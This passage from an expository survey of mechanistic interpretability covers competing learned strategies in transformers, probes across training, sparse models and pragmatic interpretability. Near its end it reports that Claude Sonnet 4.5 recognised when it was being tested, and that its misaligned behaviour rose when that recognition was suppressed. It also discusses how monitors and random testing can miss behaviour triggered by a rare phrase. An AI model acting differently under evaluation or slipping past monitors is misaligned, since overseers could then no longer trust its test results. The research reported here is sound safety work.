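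Later, the first-layer heads attended to the label itself instead of the character before it. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads learned to map each label to a typical image of its class, though they could not check this directly. The second layer could then find a match for the query and copy the label, as before.

They tested this by *checkpoint swapping*, which combines weights from different moments of the same training run. They first combined the first layer from each earlier checkpoint with the second layer from the final checkpoint. Except at the very beginning of training, each combined network behaved like the original network at the checkpoint that supplied its first layer. It used the context strategy when the original did, even though its second layer came from a network that used the hybrid strategy.

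They also did the reverse, keeping the first layer from one checkpoint and taking the second layer from later ones. The network still behaved as it had at the first layer's checkpoint. Together, the experiments show that the first layer determines which strategy the network uses and that the second layer works with either.

Another experiment measured how much the finished network's second layer depends on its first. An attention head computes a *query* (what a position is looking for), a *key* for each position (what it offers for matching) and a *value* for each position (what the head copies from it). The researchers removed the first layer's contribution to one of these at a time, and tested the network on inputs where the right label stands next to an unrelated character:

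| First layer's contribution removed from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Queries | 95.4% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The relevant keys and values come from the labels' positions, so the second layer depends mainly on what the first layer does at those positions. However, a network with only one layer learned the hybrid strategy just as well, so the ablations show which parts this network relies on without showing that the strategy requires them.

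### How the strategies help each other

Surprisingly, the context strategy appears during training even though the network ends up preferring another. Singh and colleagues also trained the network on data where the context strategy was the only way to succeed, assigning labels at random in every input so that there was nothing to remember. The network got stuck for a long time, but it learned the strategy quickly when they gave it a fixed second layer from the end of the ordinary run.

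That second layer might have been useful only because it had once been part of the context strategy. To test this, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and reused its second layer. The context strategy formed only when the layer came from a checkpoint between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. The hybrid strategy thus builds a part that the context strategy can use, but that part eventually becomes too specialised.

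The hybrid strategy does not need help from the context strategy. It developed at about the usual time even when the researchers made the context strategy impossible by stopping the first layer from attending to the previous token. Once a network had fully learned the hybrid strategy, training it on the ordinary data did not produce the context strategy. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

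They summarised it in a small mathematical model, which learns four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, by reducing this loss:

loss = (‖a′⊗b′⊗c′ − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d′⊗b′⊗c′ − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The primed letters are the target values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so an error in any list makes the product wrong. This represents how a circuit works only when all its parts do.

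- The list a is the first layer's part in the context strategy, and d is its part in the hybrid strategy. Both strategies share b and c, which represent the second layer.
- The first bracket is the error of the context strategy, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid strategy. They are multiplied, so the network can succeed by getting either one right.
- The constant μ₁ keeps the first bracket above zero. With μ₁ above zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss all the way down.
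- The last term penalises the network for having a and d at the same time, because the first layer can't fully play both roles. The constant α sets the strength of this competition.

In the simulations, a had 20 entries and d had 160, which made d slower to learn. With μ₁ and α both at 0.1, the model usually learned a first, then lost it as d grew. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since the researchers chose the terms to produce that result. But they had not expected the hybrid strategy to get briefly worse just as the context strategy was nearly complete. When they looked again at the real network's loss, they found the same effect.

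Singh and colleagues also used the model to find a way to keep the context strategy. If μ₁ is zero, both strategies can reach zero loss, and the network permanently keeps the one it learns faster. In the ordinary data, the context strategy has the harder task because it must match two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid strategy matches the query to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by using the same drawing in the example and the query. The context strategy then formed and stayed, and its score on flipped labels approached 100%.

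A 12-layer transformer showed no sign of losing the context strategy under the same change. This is a weaker test, because the larger network had not fully lost the strategy on ordinary data either.

### Fit against simplicity

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had already described a network's behaviour as a mixture of strategies that changed during training. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, which pick each new state at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each network was trained on between 4 and 2,048 chains.

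To predict the next state, a network can count how often each state occurs in the sequence, or how often each pair of consecutive states occurs. It can then predict directly from the counts, or use them to infer which training chain probably generated the sequence and predict from that chain's memorized probabilities. These choices give four algorithms. At each checkpoint, Park and colleagues found the weighted average of the four that best matched the network's predictions, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

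A network trained on 64 Markov chains first predicted from counts of single states, then from counts of pairs. After about 1,000 training steps, it slowly moved towards recalling the training chains, which improved its predictions on those chains but worsened them on new ones. In another run, the training loss fell smoothly even though the network's weights showed that it had changed algorithm several times.

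A weighted average of four algorithms is flexible, so a close match is not surprising in itself. Weights fitted only on the training chains also predicted how well the network would do on new chains, which is more impressive. But both results describe only the network's output and do not show that it contains four separate mechanisms.

Park and colleagues had to measure the weights at each checkpoint, but Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula that predicts them in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. For each of three tasks, they used a *memorising predictor*, which assumes that every input comes from one of the training tasks, and a *generalising predictor*, which assumes that it comes from the wider range of tasks from which the training tasks were drawn.

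One of their tasks is to guess the next ball from an urn. Suppose, to take a simple case, that the network has trained on just two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. It now sees three red balls and two blue ones. The memorising predictor gives the first urn a probability of 80%, and so predicts red with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The generalising predictor allows any proportion of red balls and predicts (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.57. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

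prediction = σ(η) × memorising + (1 − σ(η)) × generalising

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The function σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) turns η into a weight between 0 and 1. N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average errors on the training tasks, so the first part of η measures how much better memorising fits the data. This part grows with training, but more slowly than N.

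K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing the code and data needed to specify each predictor. The memorising predictor has to list every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, D. Early in training, the second part of η dominates and favours the simpler, generalising predictor. Later, the memorising predictor's better fit can outweigh this difference in complexity.

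Only α, β and γ are adjustable. The researchers fitted them on some combinations of N and D and checked the predictions on others:

| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation with the network's measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |
| Balls from urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |

The last column compares σ(η) with where the network's outputs fell on a scale from the generalising predictor to the memorising one. It is the more informative column because when the two predictors nearly agree, any weight would match the network's predictions well.

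The formula also predicts when a network will switch, by solving for η = 0:

N = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the fraction in brackets would make the switch take four times as long. As predicted, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, though the last two measured points deviated from the curve. If memorising has almost no advantage in fit, the switch may never happen. This agrees with what Singh and colleagues found using identical drawings, although a different model led them to run that experiment.

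The formula doesn't represent shared layers, so it can't explain why one strategy would help another form. Wurgaft and colleagues also point out that it covers only two predictors and only inputs like those in training, and that compressed size is a crude measure of how hard an algorithm is for a transformer to implement.

Simplicity can favour memorisation before it favours a general solution. In grokking, a network memorises answers before it learns the algorithm. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that memorising is the rational choice when there are too few data to justify the longer description a structured rule needs. This can't explain the later switch to the algorithm, because more passes through the same training pairs add no data. Weight decay can explain the switch, because it keeps acting after the network has fitted every pair.

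### A race between circuits and a limit on memory

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the Markov chains again to find the circuits behind the four algorithms. They concluded that the number of training chains matters for two separate reasons.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network starts recalling chains before it has learned to count pairs, and never learns to predict directly from those counts. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race in which the first circuit to become useful gets most of the further training. When they slowed the development of the pair-counting circuit without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. It rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity.

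The other threshold is at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, a network generalises first and memorises later. Above the second, they expect it to go on generalising indefinitely, though they did not observe this directly. They extrapolated the figure from how long networks trained on fewer chains took to start memorising. A different estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks had memorised, was about 5,000. Experiments on a simplified network suggest that the limit is mostly in the later part of the circuit, which has to turn a summary of the sequence into the right chain's probabilities.

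In this switch, the first layer keeps its role and the second changes, the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found. The first layer attends to the previous state in both phases. In the generalising phase, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. In the memorising phase, it averages over the whole sequence to identify the chain. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain, the network's predictions matched the other chain. The evidence that the first layer keeps its role comes from attention patterns, and checkpoint swapping would be a stronger test.

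The race also shows a limit of any formula that depends only on N and D. Near the first threshold, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed in their random starting points. Some learned early to predict from pairs, and the rest still had not done so after 50,000 steps. An average over such networks could suggest an even mixture of strategies that hardly any individual network has.

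A rise and fall in performance does not prove that circuits are competing, either. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the same pattern from theory and finds it in models that cannot learn circuits. The argument for competition in the character task therefore depends on the checkpoint swaps and the interventions on training.

### Reading scores across checkpoints

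Singh and colleagues' network scores 50% on flipped labels at two points in training. At the start, it has learned nothing and is guessing. Millions of sequences later, it has learned both strategies, and they are about equally strong. On the separate tests for each strategy, the network is at chance on both in the first case and above chance on both in the second. A researcher who had only the flipped-label score from one checkpoint could mistake a temporary mixture of the two strategies for a network that can't do the task.

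Many checkpoints near the crossover help capture the transition between strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues found that behaviour changes fastest there, so widely spaced checkpoints may show only one strategy and then the other.

A component can also keep doing the same thing while its role in the algorithm changes. The second-layer heads in the character task copy whichever label they attend to. Early in training, a researcher would reasonably identify them as part of the context strategy, and testing only the copying would give the same result after the switch. Detecting the change requires testing what determines where the heads attend, for instance by flipping labels.

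Probes can miss a change in strategy too. For example, a probe might predict the label that the input pairs with the query's class, which is always the correct answer in the training data. The probe could stay accurate throughout training because the finished network still produces that label, even though it now recalls it from memory instead of using the pairing. Testing with flipped labels would again reveal the difference.

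In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared probes' answers with the model's own answers over the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each prompt assigned tasks to six entities, added distracting text and asked for the task of one entity. At step 1,000, the model answered 330 of 400 prompts wrongly, and the best probe found the right task in 23% of those cases. By step 143,000, the model still got 272 wrong, but the probe was right in 83% of them.

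The probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to when the model could use the information. At step 8,000, the probe was still right on only 23% of the model's errors, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction for the correct task fixed 239 of 298 errors in a similar set.

On a separate test with new prompts, the scores for the candidate tasks predicted the right task about as well as the model's final state did. The scores may therefore have contained information about the right task even when a wrong task scored highest, so the late errors do not show that the model had lost the answer before its output.

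A flat probe score is equally hard to interpret. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones at 37 early checkpoints of a language model. Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely moved over the next 32,000 steps. The amount of random noise needed to make the probes fail kept changing, which suggested that the representation was still developing, but much of that change disappeared after correcting for the size of the activations.

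When a probe's accuracy falls during training, the network may no longer encode the variable, or it may encode it differently. Ravulapalli and Chadha compare a *frozen* probe, trained once and applied to every checkpoint, with a probe retrained at each checkpoint. If only the frozen probe gets worse, the network still carries the information, but in a form the old probe can't detect. If both get worse, the information is probably harder to find at the probed location, though it could have moved to another layer.

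## Whether one clean algorithm is the right thing to look for

Most of the networks described so far don't follow one simple algorithm on every input, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some still look for a single algorithm. Others would attach conditions to an explanation, study many networks at once, train networks that are easier to explain, or ask only whether an explanation is useful.

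### One algorithm as a way to predict failures

The main argument for looking for a single algorithm is that it should predict what a network does on untested inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks to test whether knowing the algorithm behind the model's correct answers helps to detect its wrong ones.

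One task is the sentence completion described earlier, in which one of two people gives something to the other. The hypothesis has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first name or the second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds this variable. For each new sentence, they copied the value from that place into the model's runs on several sentences it had already completed correctly. If the model answered the new sentence with the second name, it should now complete each old sentence with that sentence's second name. The more reliably it does so, the more likely the new answer is to be correct, according to the method. Huang and colleagues call this *counterfactual simulation*. It needs no training beyond the search for the variable and no examples of wrong answers.

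They compared it with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as adding typos or replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table uses the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

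| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing sentences (names from another language) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts (new examples in the prompt) | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams (distracting text) | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in 8 of the 10 altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe did better on the original price questions (0.955 against 0.907), but it lost most of that ability when the currency changed.

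This is good evidence that a simple hypothesis can be useful, but it does not show that the model follows it on every input. The method works because the model sometimes departs from the algorithm and the swaps detect when it does. Huang and colleagues also assume that the model's answer is probably wrong when it departs from the algorithm, which would not hold for a model with a second reliable mechanism. For instance, when a model looks up an item in a list, a check on the positional mechanism alone would flag many correct answers from the middle of the list as likely errors.

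Places with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but a few early-layer places with a high IIA predicted them poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early values correctly whether or not it goes wrong later.

A more basic difficulty is that some tasks may have no compact algorithm. The exam questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. On the original versions of these questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and the model's confidence scored 0.810.

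### Explanations with stated conditions

One could keep the simple algorithm and state the inputs on which it holds, as the combined causal models described earlier do with regions of inputs. But restricting the inputs can make every prediction correct while the explanation is still wrong about the mechanism.

Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first input to a middle unit, copies the middle unit to the output, and ignores the second input. In all the available data, the two inputs are equal. A researcher proposes that the network copies the *second* input, and aligns the hypothesis's intermediate variable with the middle unit. Every interchange intervention on these data gives the predicted result because the source's two inputs are equal, so the IIA is 1.00. But on the input (1, 0), the hypothesis predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

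A defender of conditional explanations would add "when the two inputs are equal", which removes the false prediction. Allowing such conditions makes sense because networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs and fail on specially constructed ones. If we rejected every explanation with exceptions, we would leave the networks' ordinary behaviour unexplained.

However, the condition does not correct the mistake about the mechanism. Even on (1, 1), the first input determines the output, so someone who tried to control this network by changing the second input would fail.

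More tests on the same data cannot settle the matter, because for any finite set of inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on all of them but differently on some other input. Researchers therefore need assumptions about the network that don't come from the tests, and they rarely state them.

The same problem can affect regions. In the task of adding X, Y and Z, 100 of the 1,000 triples have X equal to Z. On these triples X + Y equals Y + Z, so a network that adds X and Y first would pass every test of the hypothesis that it adds Y and Z first. The hypothesis is safe to use for predictions when X equals Z, but tests on these triples can't show which pair the network adds first. To find the order, a researcher could test triples outside the region or trace the connections inside the network. In the small example, the weights show directly that the middle unit takes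 its value from the first input.

### Many networks instead of one

Even a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. Among the models that tracked reshuffled objects, changing the order of the training data could affect whether a model used the parity shortcut. Zhong and colleagues argued for tools that describe the range of algorithms networks can learn, and their map of Clocks and Pizzas is an early example.

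A map can give the odds that a network of some type learned one algorithm or another, but someone who depends on a single language model needs to know what that model does. Making such a map for a large model would also require training hundreds of copies, which no one can afford.

Such a map also requires a way to decide whether two networks use the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that a definition that leaves out the level of detail has absurd consequences.

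Their test, *Congruity*, compares two networks without the researcher having to know what algorithm either one uses. The researcher first makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so each variant should have the same interpretation as the original. The researcher then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.

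If the two networks have different interpretations, each should be closer to its own variant than to the other network. If they share one, each comparison should go either way about half the time. Let s be the share of comparisons in which the first network is closer to its own variant, plus the same share for the second network. Then

congruity = 1 − |s − 1|

Two networks that always match their own variants better have s = 2 and a congruity of 0. If the comparisons are evenly split for both networks, s = 1 and the congruity is 1.

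Sun and Toneva first applied this to transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the six sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between variants of the same transformer. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting transformers and 0.01 between the sorting and counting transformers.

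A claim that a network runs one algorithm, or a mixture of several, is incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail. Two of the sorting procedures are the same algorithm if the description is "sort, then compare", but different algorithms if it includes how they sort. Similarly, a network with constant attention can implement the Pizza formula but not the Clock formula, so the two formulas are different interpretations by Sun and Toneva's definition. At the level of the approximate Chinese Remainder account, networks of both types implement the same interpretation.

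The test also gave sensible results for existing language models on the sentence-completion task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. But they would first need to find a circuit in each model to know which parts they can safely alter. Two Pythia models were also more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

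A congruity score can be an average over different kinds of input. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48 over all tokens. The score was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. It was no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

### Networks trained to be easier to explain

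Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the network instead of the standard for explaining it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

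They then chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

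One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the output. The circuit has nine connections, but its main components have 41 in total, so they probably have other roles in the model.

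Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Because it averages instead of counting, two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same result as one among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

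This is a strong example of a compact explanation predicting behaviour on new inputs. It also shows that a circuit can be easy to understand even when it implements only a heuristic. Sparse training made the limits of the model's partial solution visible, but it did not give the model a correct algorithm for nesting.

Making a model sparser at a fixed size reduces its ability. Making the model larger can recover some of that ability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they will probably never match the best dense models. Each of the three circuits they analysed by hand took about a day, and they had chosen those three for their apparent simplicity.

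*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continues this work at the level of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. One comparison was with Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

Explaining a sparse model does not explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model to match an existing dense model, which they left unchanged. They also trained *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They aimed to let a computation start in one model and continue in the other with nearly the same output as the original dense model. Their results are preliminary. As in the example with two equal inputs, the sparse model could also use a simpler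 method than the dense one wherever the two methods agree.

Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that ordinary networks are already built from understandable parts. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

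Cammarata acknowledges that those figures depend on how broadly one defines a job. They are also not a direct improvement on the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that he and others reported as interpretable in 2023, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns against that comparison in *I Can See Everything* (2026). According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) in the *Hindustan Times*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of neurons from that older model.

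Even if the estimates are right, researchers can know what each neuron does without knowing the algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, they could label most of the important arithmetic neurons but could not tell from the labels whether those neurons were separate heuristics or parts of one computation.

### Judging explanations by their use

Two large laboratories have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer entire networks. The team now starts from a practical problem and measures progress with a *proxy task*, a concrete test that should become easier as the team gets closer to solving the problem.

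Their reasons come partly from a disappointing year of work on sparse autoencoders. The team had judged its autoencoders by how closely their features reconstructed the original activations. Lower error seemed better, but the researchers could not say what a low but nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be for a given use. An IIA of 0.8 is hard to interpret for the same reasons. The team learned more from proxy tasks, such as testing its prediction that probes built on these features would work better on new kinds of input. That prediction turned out to be mostly false.

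Their main example of a useful partial explanation concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know what algorithm the model uses to recognise a test.

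Anthropic's interpretability team later announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what a model is doing. The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect activations directly. It also investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour after it has happened.

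*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this approach judges interpretability methods against simpler methods that don't examine the network's internals. It argues that the methods that remain will be those that scored well, whether or not they produced any understanding. Another critic, replying to the DeepMind team's statement, argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. The DeepMind team accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with time and does not want it to stop.

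A proxy task also covers only the situations its designers included. That may be enough for a monitor looking for known problems, but it is less reassuring when the problem is a behaviour nobody has seen. The value of a partial explanation therefore depends on its intended use and on what it leaves out.

### Exact on 75% of inputs, or 80% faithful on all

In Pîslar and colleagues' logic task, a combination of hypotheses fits perfectly on 75% of inputs at one layer of GPT-2 but does not describe the steps on the rest. Several single hypotheses cover every input with a faithfulness of at least 80%. As described earlier, a place the network does not use could produce the 75%. Suppose instead that another network has 1,000 possible inputs and one explanation of each kind, and that both explanations describe a correct way of doing the task and yield many successful predictions about swaps that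 should change the answer.

#### Predicting errors

Suppose the network gets 50 of the 1,000 inputs wrong. On the 750 inputs where the exact explanation applies, it does what a correct algorithm would do, so it gets them all right. The 50 errors must be among the other 250, and a person can find every error by checking only those.

The 80% explanation is much less useful for predicting errors. A correct algorithm predicts the right answer for every input, and the average doesn't show where the network departs from that algorithm. The failed swaps may not coincide with wrong answers either, because a network can answer everything correctly by another method. A rough explanation would do better if the algorithm it described had a known flaw, like the circuit that averages brackets.

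The exact explanation has an advantage only if we can tell whether a new input belongs to the 75%. This is easy with a rule such as "X is at most 3" but impossible with only a list of the original inputs. We could also use Huang and colleagues' method, which tests each new input with swaps. The same method could improve the 80% explanation by identifying which inputs cause the failures.

#### Editing the network

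Suppose someone wants to change the network's answers by replacing the value of an intermediate variable. With the exact explanation, they can make this edit on only the 750 inputs it covers. All 750 answers change as intended, and the other 250 stay the same. With the other explanation, they make the edit on all 1,000 inputs. If the edits succeed as often as the swaps did, 800 answers turn out as intended and 200 do not.

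The exact explanation leaves 250 inputs unedited, while the rough one leads to 200 failed edits. The rough explanation is therefore better only if a failed edit is less than 1.25 times as bad as leaving an input unedited. That may be true when a failed edit leaves the answer unchanged, but not when it produces a new mistake.

Edits meant to change an answer may also succeed less often than the swaps did, because an IIA includes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. In the logic task, about 75% of swaps are of this type. If the network passes all of them, an overall IIA of 0.80 means that it passes only a fifth of the swaps that should change the answer (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80).

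#### Ruling out a behaviour on rare inputs

Safety often depends on whether a network ever does something harmful. The 80% explanation cannot rule this out for any input. If the network behaved differently on one input in 10,000, the IIA would change by at most about 0.0002, which is far too little to notice.

If researchers have tested every swap among the 750 inputs, the exact explanation can rule the behaviour out on those inputs, leaving 250 to search. But a harmful exception is most likely to be among those 250, because a region selected for fitting a simple algorithm will tend to exclude unusual behaviour.

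Language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so "exact" can only mean that no test has failed yet. A failure that affects one random test in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests to find reliably. If someone has made the failure depend on a particular phrase, random tests may never include that phrase. In the *Hindustan Times* article, Nanda raises a related doubt about Cammarata's neurons, which is that a neuron with an obvious everyday meaning may still contribute to something harmful in an unusual combination with others.

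Monitoring is easier than proof because a monitor may get several chances to catch the same behaviour. Rob Wiblin (2025), introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful alongside other safety techniques. If the misses are independent, the monitor will miss a concept it can detect five times in a row only once in 100,000 cases, but it will always miss a concept in the other 10%.
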